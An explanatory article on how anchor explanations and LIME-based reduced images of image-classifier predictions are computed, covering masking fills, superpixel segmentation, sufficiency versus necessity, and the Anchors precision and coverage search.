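# Anchor explanations of image classifications: reduced image regions compared with saliency maps

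## Image classifiers, hidden pixels and two ways to picture an explanation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and scores every label on a fixed list, such as "beagle", "washbasin" or "electric guitar". Its answer is the label with the highest score. An anchor explanation of an answer shows only the parts of the picture that supported the label and hides the rest. The better-known alternative, the saliency map or heatmap, shows the whole picture and colours each spot by how important it was for the label. People use both to find out, for instance, whether a classifier recognised a car from its bodywork or from the road behind it.

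The classifiers in most of this research are neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Their scores add up to one, so people usually read them as probabilities. Even the top label can be uncertain. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced an explanation method called LIME and applied it to a photograph that Google's Inception network had scored 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The top label was wrong, because the guitar was acoustic. LIME explained each of the three labels separately, with its own patches of the photograph, because an explanation always concerns one label and the same picture can support several.

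Such a network has millions of adjustable numbers, and a person learns very little from reading them. Many explanation methods therefore treat the classifier as a black box, feeding it pictures and recording the scores without looking inside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, write the classifier as f and the picture as x, and aim to explain the single prediction f(x). They assume that the classifier as a whole is too complicated to describe briefly, but that its behaviour around one picture may be simple enough. Schuessler and Weiß (2019), in *Minimalistic Explanations*, call such explanations post-hoc, meaning that they account for a prediction after it is made without uncovering the mechanism that produced it.

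With only inputs and outputs to work with, the obvious experiment is to take something away and see whether the scores move. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 existing methods that do this in one form or another, and traced the idea back to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", the comparison of two cases that are alike except in one respect. By their analysis three choices fix a removal method: how it removes parts of the input, which output it watches, and how it boils the results down. The last step typically yields either a score for every part, which is the raw material of a heatmap, or a selected subset of parts, which one can show as a cut-down picture. (Some heatmaps come from the network's internals instead and involve no removal at all.)

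### Superpixels, masks and fills

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels, too many to try every combination. Many methods therefore first use a segmentation algorithm to divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels with similar colour or texture. Fifty superpixels still allow about a million billion combinations, but a method can learn from a sample of them. Superpixels are also easier to interpret than single pixels, because a person can recognise a patch of brown fur. However, the segmentation doesn't depend on the classifier, so the patches follow edges of colour and texture whether or not those edges matter for the label.

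The record of which pixels stay and which go is the mask. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define it as a grid with one entry per pixel: 1 means that the pixel keeps its original value, and 0 means that some other value takes its place. That other value is the fill. If x is the original picture, m the mask and b the fill, the altered picture is

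m × x + (1 − m) × b

worked out pixel by pixel. This is a hard mask, all or nothing. A soft mask also allows values in between, so that an entry of 0.5 produces an even blend of picture and fill. The fill may be a single colour, but it need not be. Kelly and Chockler's definition lets b be a whole second picture, in which case the surviving pixels sit on top of an unrelated scene.

### One photograph, two pictures

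Imagine a photograph of a beagle with a red collar, standing on grass, which a classifier labels "beagle".

A heatmap of this prediction is a grid of scores the size of the photograph, usually laid over it in colour. The muzzle and one ear might be red, the collar orange, the legs a weak yellow, and the grass blue. Everything in the photograph remains visible, and the colours are graded, so a viewer can compare the collar with the legs. The map has no natural edge, so the viewer, or whoever chose the colour scale, decides where the "important" part ends.

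The other kind of picture is a reduced image, which shows only a chosen region of the original photograph and hides everything else. Here the viewer might see the muzzle, one ear and a piece of collar, with ragged outlines where the superpixels end and flat grey in place of the legs and grass. Each patch is either shown or hidden, so the picture doesn't rank the muzzle above the collar. The viewer can test the explanation by running the classifier on the reduced image and checking whether it still predicts "beagle".

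### Why there is no neutral way to hide a pixel

That test is imperfect because an ordinary image network, unlike a person, cannot ignore part of a photograph. It has no input that means "missing". Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that convolutional networks slide small filters across the picture and need a value at every position, so any hidden pixels must be replaced with something. The usual replacements are black, a random colour, noise or a blurred copy of the same region, and Jain and colleagues find no clear justification for treating any of them as equivalent to absence.

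The classifier can even label the fill instead of the picture's content. In one example, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, correctly labelled a photograph of a flatworm, but its answer changed to "crossword puzzle", which fits a picture covered in black squares, after the researchers blacked out scattered square patches. Other patterns of masking gave "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". Across many ImageNet pictures, the network's answers drifted towards a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and once a quarter of a picture was black they had largely lost any connection with its content. The loss of real information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the answers also flipped rapidly when the researchers hid the least relevant patches first.

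The fill colour also affects the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same network with eight different fill colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. Explanations made with different colours agreed only slightly more than explanations drawn at random. So a reader who sees a LIME explanation of a ResNet-50 prediction but isn't told the fill colour lacks a good part of what determined the explanation.

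Vision transformers, a newer type of network, can avoid this problem. They cut the picture into square tiles and process these as a set, so an experimenter can discard a tile without replacing it. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows partly masked pictures that transformers still classify correctly with the tiles discarded, while ResNet-50 gives plausible but wrong answers. Discarding tiles requires altering how the network runs, which a person with black-box access usually can't do. Blacking out the tiles instead brings the problem back. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans and then blacked out tiles that had nothing to do with the tumour. In their example, the answer changed from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour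 was still visible. They propose a small correction to the network's output scores, trained so that masked pictures get the same label as the originals. The correction takes little computation and needs no access to the network's internals, but the resulting explanation describes the network together with the correction.

A better fill probably would not settle the matter in general. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) state in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that no correct choice exists, and give the example of a classifier that detects grey boxes. Grey is the usual "neutral" fill for natural photographs, but for that classifier it would be the most informative colour. A statement such as "this region is enough for the label" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the rest of the image, such as grey, blur or other photographs.

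### Contributing, being enough and being needed

If the collar in the beagle photograph raised the score for "beagle", it contributed to the classification, but it may not be sufficient or necessary for the label. A region is sufficient if the classifier still gives the original label when the region is shown alone against a stated fill. It is necessary if hiding only that region changes the label.

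A toy classifier from *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) makes the difference easy to compute. It adds up the weights of three features, here called head (0.4), collar (0.1) and legs (0.1), and outputs yes if the total reaches 0.5. The last column below shows a more lenient version, which outputs yes from 0.2 upwards.

| Visible parts | Total | "Beagle" at 0.5? | "Beagle" at 0.2? |
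|---|---|---|---|
| Head, collar, legs | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| Head, collar | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Head, legs | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Head | 0.4 | no | yes |
| Collar, legs | 0.2 | no | yes |
| Collar | 0.1 | no | no |

At the stricter threshold the head is necessary, because the collar and legs reach only 0.2 without it, but it is not sufficient, because it reaches only 0.4 alone. The head and collar together are sufficient, and so are the head and legs, so one picture can have more than one sufficient region. At the lenient threshold the head is sufficient but no longer necessary, because the collar and legs are now sufficient together. The collar contributes 0.1 at both thresholds and is neither sufficient nor necessary at either. Since the weights don't change with the threshold, a heatmap that showed only the weights would look the same in both cases.

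A feature can contribute to a prediction without being necessary or sufficient for it, and this happens in practice. On tables of personal data used to predict income and credit risk, Mothilal and Tan found that the features ranked highest by LIME, and by SHAP, another widely used scoring method, were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) likewise argues, from experiments on credit and spam data, that a list of top-ranked features may fail to explain the prediction at hand. Neither result is about photographs, which have far more features and where neighbouring features carry overlapping information, so the frequencies may not transfer, but the logical distinction still applies.

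In the toy classifier, which sums weights, revealing more of the dog can only help. Real networks are also less predictable than this. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet-50 labels "ladybug" with a score of 0.46, and a small set of its pixels that gets the same label when everything else is hidden. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt. Restoring the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug". A sufficient region has therefore been tested against only one particular background, and may not produce the same label when part of the real background is restored.

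Methods also differ in what counts as keeping the prediction. Kelly and Chockler require only that the top label stay the same, and one of their sufficient regions, for a washbasin, scores 0.04 where the full photograph scored 0.6. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) requires the visible superpixels, with the rest blurred, to keep at least 90% of the original score. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) averages the output over many random fills and calls a region sufficient if that average stays within a chosen distance of the original output. It calls a region necessary only if hiding it lowers the output to about what the model gives when the whole input is fill, which is stricter than requiring a change of label. The paper also notes that a sufficient region can fail to be necessary, which happens whenever the rest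 of the input holds important features of its own.

### Two things called an anchor

The word "anchor" has been used for both sides of this distinction. Schuessler and Weiß define an anchor as "the reduction of the input image to the regions that supported" a label. They used LIME to weight each superpixel and kept the ones that supported the label. Their procedure does not check that the classifier gives the reduced image the same label, so the label may change. The result is better called a LIME-based anchor, a reduced image showing the superpixels to which LIME gave the largest positive weights.

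The other use is older. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) call a set of features an anchor if changes to everything else almost never alter the prediction. For a photograph of a zebra, they held some superpixels fixed and replaced the others with random pictures, and the Inception network still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time. The fixed superpixels are therefore a high-precision anchor, where precision is the share of altered pictures that keep the label. (Coverage is the share of altered pictures to which the anchor applies.) The fixed superpixels included neither a head nor four legs, which a person would probably have wanted to see.

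It is easy to mistake a LIME-based anchor for a high-precision one, because the same three researchers developed LIME and the high-precision anchor, and the two kinds of picture can look exactly alike, with a few irregular patches on grey. A viewer who makes this mistake would assume a test that was never run. The grey in the zebra picture can also mislead viewers about how its test worked. It marks the superpixels that were free to vary, which the test filled in from other photographs.

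## Reduced images made from LIME weights

Schuessler and Weiß wanted to know whether a few regions of a photograph can convey why a classifier chose its label. They photographed seven everyday objects and labelled each photograph with Inception v3, a version of Google's Inception network trained on ImageNet. They then reduced each photograph to a LIME-based anchor for the predicted label and smoothed the anchor's edges by hand.

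One photograph showed a digital watch, which the network labelled "clock". The reduced image made from LIME's weights showed the digits for the seconds and an area extending down towards the date. A volunteer marking the same photograph by hand circled the large digits of the time instead. Another network would probably have left different patches, since Schuessler and Weiß note that other architectures, such as VGG-16, produce different anchors. How much a viewer can conclude from such an image depends on what LIME's weights measure.

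### How LIME computes a weight

LIME fits a very simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one photograph. The simple model is a sum with one weight per superpixel, and LIME builds it in five steps:

1. LIME divides the photograph into superpixels.
2. LIME makes many altered copies of the photograph, hiding a random subset of superpixels behind a fill in each. It records every copy as a list of ones (visible) and zeros (hidden).
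3. The classifier scores each copy for the label in question.
4. LIME gives each copy a closeness value, which is higher when the copy has fewer hidden superpixels.
5. LIME chooses the weights that best reproduce the classifier's scores, with close copies counting for more.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the simple model is g(z′) = w · z′, where z′ is the list of ones and zeros and w holds the weights. LIME looks for the w that minimises

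Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies. For a copy z, f(z) is the classifier's score and g(z′) is the simple model's estimate of it. The closeness value π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original photograph x grows, at a rate set by σ. The last term, Ω(g), is infinite if more than K weights differ from zero, which limits the explanation to at most K superpixels. An exact solution would take too long to compute, so Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin selected K superpixels with Lasso, a regression technique that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fitted their weights by least squares. For their guitar photograph they set K to 10, showed only superpixels with positive weights and greyed out the rest.

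Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out what the weights converge to as the number of copies grows. If LIME hides each superpixel half the time and all copies count about equally, the weight of a superpixel is the label's average score when that superpixel is visible minus its average score when it is hidden. A positive weight therefore means that the superpixel raised the score on average across copies in which about half of the other superpixels were hidden.

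### The settings behind the picture

Most people run LIME through the software package that Ribeiro published, and many of them presumably leave its settings alone. According to the package's source code, of which the website uithub hosts a text copy, the defaults for images are these:

| Choice | Default |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | Quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position |
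| Fill in the altered copies | Each superpixel's own average colour |
| Number of altered copies | 1,000, including the unaltered photograph |
| Chance of hiding a superpixel | One half |
| Closeness | Based on cosine distance, with a width of 0.25 |
| Simple model | Ridge regression (least squares with a slight pull towards zero) on all superpixels |
| Superpixels shown | The five with the largest positive weights |
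| Rest of the photograph | Left visible |

Unlike the 2016 design, the package fits a weight to every superpixel and selects which ones to show only when the user displays the result. The number five is therefore a display setting, unrelated to how many superpixels the classifier needs. The display leaves out negative weights, so the viewer can't tell a superpixel that lowered the score from one that made no difference.

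The last row of the table means that LIME doesn't output a reduced image by default. To get one, a user has to switch on an option that replaces the rest of the photograph with zeros, which look black or grey depending on how the pixel values are scaled. The reduced image then has a different fill from the altered copies that produced the weights, and it shows far less of the photograph. Garreau and Mardaoui counted about 60 superpixels per photograph on average, so a typical copy has about 30 visible, and the chance that a copy has five or fewer is below one in a hundred billion. LIME has therefore practically never run the classifier on an image like the reduced one.

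LIME's default fill replaces a patch with its average colour, which changes very little if the patch was already nearly uniform. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that such a patch could get a weight near zero even though it matters for the prediction. In the beagle photograph, a plain red collar would look much the same after LIME replaced it, so it might be missing from the reduced image even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

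Segmentation probably matters most. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a ResNet-50 network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 correctly recognised infected cells, they compared LIME's top superpixel with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection. They measured overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area, so 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.52 with LIME's default version of Quickshift, 0.89 with a tuned version, and 0.98 with the Compact-Watershed algorithm. The researchers tuned the settings to maximise this overlap, which inflates the higher figures, and a match with a person's marking doesn't prove that the network used the same area. But the network and the cells were the same throughout, so the differences between the pictures came from the segmentation.

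An unsuitable segmentation can also hide a classifier's mistakes. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, studied a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Many documents in its training collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and networks learn to rely on the code instead of the rest of the document. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME on 60 documents, once with SLIC, another common superpixel algorithm, and once with boxes drawn around each piece of text by text-recognition software. With the boxes, the code was the most important region in 15 documents. With SLIC, it was among the top five in only 5 of those 15, and in the other 10 its average rank was about 39, because SLIC had merged the small code with the background. A reduced image made from the top five SLIC superpixels would have omitted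 the code for those 10 documents.

Making the superpixels smaller doesn't always help. According to the *plot_superpixels function* page in the documentation for LIME's version in the programming language R, if the segmentation splits an important object into too many pieces, nearly every altered copy damages the object beyond recognition, leaving LIME little to learn from. The right number of pieces depends on the object's size in the photograph, which the software can't determine in advance.

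### Why a positive weight does not make a region sufficient

Suppose a classifier gives "beagle" a score of 1 if three superpixels, the muzzle, the ear and the collar, are all visible, and 0 otherwise. LIME hides each superpixel half the time. The muzzle is visible in four of the eight equally likely combinations of the three, and only one of those four also includes the ear and the collar. The average score is therefore 0.25 with the muzzle visible and 0 with it hidden, so the muzzle gets a least-squares weight of 0.25. The ear and the collar get the same weight. No other superpixel affects the score, so these three have the largest weights. But a reduced image of the top two leaves out one of the three, so it scores 0 and loses the "beagle" label.

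A second classifier gives "beagle" a score of 1 if at least one of the three regions is visible. With the muzzle visible, the score is always 1. With the muzzle hidden, the score is 1 in three of the four combinations, so it averages 0.75 and the muzzle's weight is again 0.25.

| Visible superpixels (of the three) | Score if all three are needed | Score if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
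| One | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |
| LIME weight of each | 0.25 | 0.25 |

LIME would produce the same reduced image for both classifiers, even though one requires every patch in the image and the other requires only one, no matter which. The two fitted models differ only in their constant term, which the image doesn't show.

Garreau and Mardaoui proved a general version of the first case, for a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape is spread over p superpixels, each gets a weight of about 1/2^(p−1), which is 1 for a single superpixel, 0.5 for two and 0.25 for three. Runs of LIME on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 copies each, matched the prediction. The weights halve even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into another superpixel, so they depend partly on where the segmentation cuts. If the shape were spread over six superpixels,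 each would get a weight of about 0.03, and the default display of five would leave one out and lose the label.

Real networks rarely behave so rigidly, and the top superpixels often do account for much of the score. But Telnoff and colleagues found a case where they accounted for almost none of it. They started from a fully blacked-out document, restored the regions in order of LIME weight, and averaged the label's score over the process. The average was 0.37 with SLIC superpixels and 0.08 with Quickshift, LIME's default algorithm. With Quickshift, the score stayed close to zero for most of the process, so the highest-ranked superpixels were far from sufficient. Yet hiding the same superpixels first, starting from the full document, made the score collapse quickly. Blacking out regions changes a mostly white page drastically, and the results may be better for photographs.

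A poor fit between LIME's simple model and the classifier is a partial warning sign. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin acknowledged that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the photograph, there may be no faithful explanation of this simple kind, and they suggested estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) likewise treats LIME explanations as meaningful only if the simple model approximates the original one well. The package measures this fit with R², the share of the variation in the scores that the simple model accounts for. R² is only 0.43 in both beagle examples, and in the document study it averaged 0.39 with Quickshift and 0.22 with SLIC. A reader who sees only the reduced image can't tell how good the fit is. Even when R² is reported, a low value shows that the weights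 miss something but not whether the visible patches are too few or more than enough.

It therefore makes sense to think of a LIME-based anchor as a coarse heatmap with a cut-off. Garreau and Mardaoui found a direct link between LIME and integrated gradients, a common heatmap method that averages the network's sensitivity to each pixel while the picture changes gradually from the fill to the original. They added up these pixel scores within each superpixel and compared the top five superpixels with LIME's top five. For Inception v3, the overlap was 0.35 on the same scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give about 0.05. For simpler networks on small images, it was 0.7 or more.

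### Whether a second run gives the same picture

Because LIME hides superpixels at random, two runs on the same photograph can produce different weights. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows two explanations of one image made with different random seeds. Their overlap is below 0.4, even though each run used 16,384 altered copies. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes a related failure, in which an unlucky sample leaves all the weights small and nearly equal, so no region stands out.

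*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, keeping the segmentation fixed, and measured how consistently the runs ranked the ten superpixels with the largest average weights. Agreement averaged 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. Two LIME variants that filled the hidden areas with realistic content scored lower, at 0.85 and 0.72. This test is easier than the one in *GLIME* because it compares how the runs ordered ten fixed superpixels, not whether each run would have picked the same ten.

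The closeness formula probably also explains part of the gap. Tan and colleagues trace the instability to a formula based on the number of hidden superpixels. With 20 superpixels and σ at 0.25, a copy with half of them hidden gets a closeness value of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so nearly all the copies have almost no influence on the fit and the pull towards zero dominates. They instead generate copies close to the original, which leads to the same weights with far fewer copies. However, the package's default formula uses cosine distance and gives a half-hidden copy a value of about 0.5, so the extreme case in *GLIME* isn't typical of how people usually run the package.

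The number and shape of the regions also affect how stable the weights are. Telnoff and colleagues compared how repeated runs ranked all the regions of a document and found an average correlation of 0.43 with Quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC and 0.93 with text boxes. Finer divisions of the page were less stable because LIME had to estimate more weights from the same number of copies. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weights converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their theorem needs to guarantee this rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, which is impractical at 60. A user can instead run LIME several times with different seeds and check whether it picks the same patches. Agreement would rule out bad luck in the sampling, but it wouldn't make the patches sufficient, since in the three-superpixel example the weights are 0.25 however many copies LIME draws.

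### Parts without their arrangement

Even with perfect weights, a set of regions doesn't show whether the regions matter because they occur together or in a particular arrangement. People often gave such reasons when Schuessler and Weiß asked volunteers to mark the parts of a photograph that had decided their label, and they often circled several overlapping or connected regions. One volunteer saw a key in a photograph of a bottle opener and drew circles over almost the entire object, because the arrangement as a whole made it look like a key. Schuessler and Weiß conclude that such an explanation can't be translated into a set of regions, and that anchors can therefore communicate very few of the reasons behind a decision.

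LIME has the same limitation for two reasons. Its simple model has one weight per superpixel and no term for pairs or groups, which is why it couldn't distinguish the two beagle classifiers. LIME also hides patches but never moves them. Suppose one network responded to any shiny metal with a notched edge, and another responded only to a notched edge at the end of a long shaft. The same patches might get high weights for both. Because the patches are still in their original places, a viewer would see a key in either reduced image and might wrongly credit the first network with recognising the shape of a key.

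Some reasons for a label don't correspond to any region of the image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular superpixels can't explain the label. LIME would still rank the superpixels, and the display would show up to five of them with positive weights.

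## Anchors as rules that hold the label fixed

LIME ranks the patches (superpixels) of a photograph by weight and shows the user the top few, whether or not they are enough for the classifier to give the label. To find a high-precision anchor, the software proposes a set of superpixels, runs the classifier on many altered photographs that contain them, and accepts the set only if the label almost always stays the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin described this procedure in a 2016 workshop paper, and in 2018 they changed both the search and the definition of the best anchor.

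### From the shortest rule to the one with the most coverage

An anchor is an if-then rule. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, if a film review contains both "not" and "bad", the classifier predicts "positive" almost regardless of the rest of the review. For a photograph, each condition requires one superpixel to keep its original appearance. The rule applies to an altered photograph only if every superpixel in the rule is unchanged.

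Testing a rule requires a supply of altered photographs. Let D be a random procedure that alters the original photograph x, and let D(z|A) be the same procedure limited to altered photographs z to which rule A applies. The precision of the rule is

prec(A) = E over D(z|A) of [1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0]

where E stands for the average. This is the share of altered photographs that keep the original label, among those that contain the anchor.

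In the 2016 version, Ribeiro and colleagues looked for the shortest rule with enough precision:

minimise |A| subject to prec(A) ≥ 0.95

Here |A| is the number of conditions. Without a preference for short rules, a rule that fixes every superpixel would solve the problem but be useless, since it leaves nothing to alter and is always perfectly precise. Length also stood in for the reader's effort. The zebra anchor came from this version. Its altered photographs looked nothing like real ones, but Ribeiro and colleagues argued that using random pictures gives more robust explanations than using grey or dark patches. A rule that holds across many backgrounds has passed a broader test than one that holds for a single colour.

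The 2018 version replaces length with coverage, the share of all altered photographs to which the rule applies:

cov(A) = E over D(z) of [1 if A applies to z, otherwise 0]

The best anchor is now the one with the most coverage among those that are precise enough:

maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The threshold τ is the required precision, and δ is the accepted risk that a rule falls short of it. The condition includes a probability because nobody can compute the exact precision of a rule for an arbitrary black box. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) distinguishes the true precision from the estimate the software gets by sampling. With both τ and 1 − δ at 0.95, the claim, made with at least 95% confidence, is that the label stays the same in at least 95% of the altered photographs.

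### How the search works

There are far too many possible rules to test them all, so the software builds them up from nothing:

1. The search starts with the empty rule, which has no conditions and applies to every altered photograph.
2. It makes one candidate for each superpixel that it could add.
3. It runs the classifier on altered photographs containing each candidate until it can tell which candidates are the most precise.
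4. It keeps the best B candidates and checks whether any of them meets the precision condition.
5. It extends each of the B candidates by one more superpixel and repeats the comparison.
6. It stops when no extension could have more coverage than the best valid anchor so far, and returns that anchor.

Most of the classifier runs happen in the third step. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this step as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule corresponds to a machine, and each play means running the classifier on one altered photograph that contains the candidate. The play wins if the label stays the same.

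KL-LUCB, an existing bandit algorithm, decides which candidate to play next. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence limit for the precision of each one. When it needs a single winner, it repeatedly samples two candidates: the leader, which has the highest estimated precision, and the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the rival's upper limit is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower limit. If A is the chosen rule and A* the truly best candidate, then

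P(prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Poor candidates use few samples because their upper limits soon fall below those of the better candidates. To find the best B candidates instead of one, the algorithm separates the top group from the rest in the same way. The software then compares promising candidates with τ. If τ lies between a rule's lower and upper limits, the software keeps sampling until the rule clearly passes or fails.

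If a rule's true precision were below 95%, the chance that 59 altered photographs in a row would all keep the label would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 successes without a failure support 95% precision at 95% confidence. With one failure, the rule would need 93 samples. The 2016 version used Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound that would require 600 successes in a row for the same conclusion. KL-LUCB's limits use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are, and are much tighter than Hoeffding's when precision is close to 1. They still require more than 59 samples because they have to hold for many candidates over many rounds.

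Keeping B candidates, called beam search, protects against a bad first choice. Suppose a photograph has seven superpixels and D hides each one half the time. The label stays the same if the ear and muzzle are both visible, or if the tail is visible with at least two of the four legs. The tail alone has a precision of 0.77, against 0.67 for the ear or the muzzle. A search that kept only the best candidate would pick the tail, add a leg to reach 0.91, and add a second leg to reach 1, returning three superpixels. A search that also kept the ear would find in the second round that two superpixels, the ear and muzzle, are enough.

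Ribeiro and colleagues used these settings in 2018:

| Setting | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Required precision | 0.95 |
| B | Candidates kept in each round | 10 |
| ε | Tolerated loss of precision when choosing candidates | 0.1 |
| δ | Accepted chance of error | 0.05 |

A tolerance of 0.1 is fairly loose because a candidate with a precision of 0.80 could replace one with 0.90. The tolerance affects which rules the search pursues, but the final anchor must still pass the test against τ. Ribeiro and colleagues left the effect of changing the settings to later work.

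The search can also add irrelevant conditions to an anchor. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical analysis of anchors for text, describes a classifier that ignored the word "indie", yet the default software included the word in a few anchors. The paper attributes this error to shortcuts in the default search, because an exhaustive search provably can't make it. The same shortcuts could presumably add an irrelevant patch of background to an image anchor.

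The procedure is slow even with the shortcuts. The 2018 explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes each. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 61 seconds per photograph for YOLOv8, a common image network, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using powerful graphics processors. Their method cuts this to 32 seconds. It finds a similar photograph that it has already explained, takes a rough rule from an early stage of the search for that explanation, and swaps each superpixel in the rule for the most similar one in the new photograph. It then adds superpixels until the precision is high enough. Yu and colleagues report setting δ to 0.6, which by the definition above requires only 40% confidence, so a search at the 2018 setting would probably take longer.

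### An example with four superpixels

Suppose the beagle photograph has four superpixels: collar, ear, muzzle and grass. D hides each with probability 1/2, unless the rule keeps it visible. The classifier still predicts "beagle" if the collar is visible, or if the ear and muzzle are both visible, and the grass makes no difference.

Under the empty rule, the collar is visible half the time. In the other half, the ear and muzzle are both visible a quarter of the time. The precision is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.625. If the rule keeps the ear visible, the label is lost only when the collar and muzzle are both hidden. This happens a quarter of the time, so the precision is 0.75.

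| Rule | Precision | Coverage | Valid at 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.625 | 1 | no |
| Grass | 0.625 | 1/2 | no |
| Ear | 0.75 | 1/2 | no |
| Muzzle | 0.75 | 1/2 | no |
| Collar | 1 | 1/2 | yes |
| Ear and muzzle | 1 | 1/4 | yes |

The search finds the collar in its first round. Any rule with two superpixels has coverage of 1/4, less than the collar's 1/2, so the search stops without testing the ear and muzzle together. The reduced image shows a collar on a grey background.

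This is correct, because the collar alone is enough to keep the label fixed. But a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier ignores the dog's face, when the ear and muzzle together would have fixed the label just as well. The anchor is the preferred rule among those that passed, and the display doesn't show how many others there were. The collar also isn't necessary, since hiding only the collar leaves the label unchanged. For the same classifier, LIME's weights would be 0.75 for the collar, 0.25 each for the ear and muzzle, and 0 for the grass. These weights would show that the face matters, but not that the collar is enough by itself.

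### What coverage means for a photograph

The best-known image anchor in the 2018 paper explains why Inception v3 labelled a photograph "beagle". It consists of several parts of the dog. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it by keeping these parts and covering the rest with other photographs, producing beagle fragments under water, in the sky and on a human body. They show some of the collages that the network still labelled "beagle" with a score above 0.9, and conclude that legs, for example, are less essential to the network than people would expect. Because they show only collages that kept the label, readers can't tell which backgrounds would change it.

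Ribeiro and colleagues call the collages quite unrealistic. They write that the image explanations gave some insight but can't be compared across images. Part of the problem is the fill, since a network may respond to a collage in ways it never would to an ordinary photograph. Coverage also loses much of its meaning when the rule concerns patches of a single photograph.

A rule for text or tables can apply to new cases. The rule about "not" and "bad" applies to any review containing both words, and a rule about unmarried people with no capital gains applies to all of them. Coverage then measures how much of the classifier's behaviour the rule describes. On data about released prisoners, a randomly chosen anchor for one model covered 4.8% of the test cases on average, while ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half.

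An image anchor covers only altered copies of its own photograph. Its conditions refer to particular patches at particular positions, and a photograph of another beagle contains none of them. A collection of image anchors therefore can't describe the classifier the way ten table rules can.

Even within one photograph, coverage contains little information. If D shows each superpixel independently with probability 1/2, a rule with k superpixels has a coverage of 1/2ᵏ, whichever superpixels they are. The rule with the most coverage is then the one with the fewest superpixels, which was the criterion in 2016. Adding a superpixel halves the coverage whether it takes up half the sky or contains only an eye, so the anchor with the most coverage isn't necessarily the smallest region.

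The choice of anchor also depends on the segmentation. Suppose the algorithm had cut the beagle's collar in two, and the classifier needed both halves. The collar's coverage would fall to 1/4, matching that of the ear and muzzle. Because the software estimates coverage from random samples, the viewer could then see either anchor by chance, even with the same classifier and photograph.

In the 2018 description of anchors for images, another photograph covers all the superpixels outside the anchor, which creates a further difficulty. If this is taken literally, the empty rule hides the whole original every time, and every other rule has a coverage of zero. For coverage to be useful, D has to leave some superpixels visible by chance. But this changes what precision measures, as a widely available version of the software shows.

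### The Alibi implementation

Alibi is an open-source library of explanation methods that builds on code published by Ribeiro. According to its documentation, users can choose between three segmentation algorithms (Felzenszwalb, SLIC and Quickshift) or supply their own. In the documentation's example, SLIC divides a photograph of a Persian cat into roughly 15 superpixels. The default precision threshold is 0.95. The software runs the classifier on batches of 100 altered images and estimates coverage from 10,000 samples.

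If the user supplies background pictures, Alibi lays them over the hidden superpixels, as in the 2018 paper. Otherwise, it fills each hidden superpixel with that superpixel's average colour. Two Alibi anchors can therefore look alike and have the same stated precision, even though one was tested with a variety of unrelated scenes and the other only with averaged colours from the same photograph.

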